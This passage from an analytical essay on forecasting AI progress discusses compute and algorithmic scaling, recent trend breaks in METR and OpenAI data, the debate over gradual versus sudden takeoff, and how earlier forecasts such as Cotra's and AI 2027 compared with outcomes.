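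They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. The forecast assumes no feedback loop in which AI systems speed up research without extra compute, so its dates would be too late if such a loop had started.

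The recent acceleration is hard to explain within this model. If research compute has grown about fivefold a year, as training compute has, its growth would have had to rise to about 23-fold a year to shorten the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6. The constant c or something else probably changed.

Ho and colleagues divide progress into growth in compute and improvements in algorithms. From three families of Llama models, they estimate that fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 capability units a year. Better algorithms add another 0.30 or so, equivalent to needing one-sixth as much compute each year for the same result. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

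Epoch AI notes that in 2024 developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and models began to spend far more compute on each answer. Pretraining compute does not necessarily reflect either change. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the small reasoning model o3-mini scores 2.29, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest model yet.

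Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how stable the relationship between compute and scores is. They used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate, for any given amount of pretraining compute, the score that 98% of versions fall below. They call this a capability boundary, but it is a ceiling on scores, not a threshold between regimes. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

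On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the old ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the target. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old ceiling. The latest ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP was 54%, higher than an earlier fit would have given. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training method could raise any of the ceilings in the same way.

This limits what a boundary-first method can do with compute as its only input. If a new training method causes a jump, models with the same compute will lie on both sides of it, so no compute threshold can separate them. A forecaster could add reinforcement learning as another input, but in 2023 almost no large models existed from which to estimate its effect.

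### Two newer breaks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study a second speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate of 1.9 times and METR's caution about the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change.

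Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted well. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour caused much of the speed-up but thinks reinforcement learning also made progress easier.

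OpenAI's pretraining loss shows another break in trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. If that is right, the loss won't keep falling at the faster rate.

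The combined scores don't show the 2026 break, so a forecaster who watched only those scores would have missed it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures, that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures only the prediction of one token at a time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A forecaster who watched only the loss could therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

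### Gradual or sudden progress

People were debating whether AI would advance gradually before these trend lines existed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely useful AI, someone will build a slightly less useful one. He reasoned that many developers are looking for profitable improvements, so they are unlikely to leave a large one undiscovered until the last moment. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

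Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a more abrupt change. He points out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on useful skills. The gap between the species is therefore, he argued, a poor guide to AI progress.

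Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction doesn't grow until each fission causes, on average, more than one other. The example supports his claim that a small change can have an enormous effect. But the physicists who built the first pile in 1942 could predict when the reaction would sustain itself, because their neutron measurements changed smoothly as they added material and they knew which formula to use.

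In 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had considered this about twice as likely as Christiano did, the result is only modest evidence for his wider view that AI progress will be sudden. Trend lines over the same period look more gradual, and Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps.

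AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which it measures by how many years of progress at the past rate happened at once. It found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. About a third of the trends it studied contained such a discontinuity, but because the trends covered long periods, the average rate was about one per trend per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in a given trend within the next decade is about 1%.

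The survey is a weak basis for a forecast about AI. The researchers looked for trends that seemed discontinuous, so the rate they found is probably too high for technology in general. Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in power per dollar. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes it very hard for one to qualify in a field that moves quickly. At a 7-month doubling time, a fourfold jump in the horizon equals only 14 months of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would require the horizon to grow about 145,000-fold at once.

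### How past forecasts turned out

In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, and Cotra had warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons as long as 100 hours. Still, the February result was weak evidence for such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

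In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario based on the expectation that growth in the horizon would keep accelerating. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Early results fell behind the scenario. Commenters on tdo's thread noted that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. They also read its graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, compared with GPT-5's 25 minutes in August.

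Yet a scenario that is too fast on benchmarks can still be too slow on research. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule for faster AI research. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for the overall speedup is a factor of about 2, though its range starts at 1.3 and some of the speedup may have causes other than AI.

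Forecasts of benchmark results are also a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Those forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as both. The gaps reflect differences in the tasks as well as forecasting error, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while research at a company is often neither. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied, so a fixed conversion from benchmark time to working time wouldn't have corrected the forecasts.
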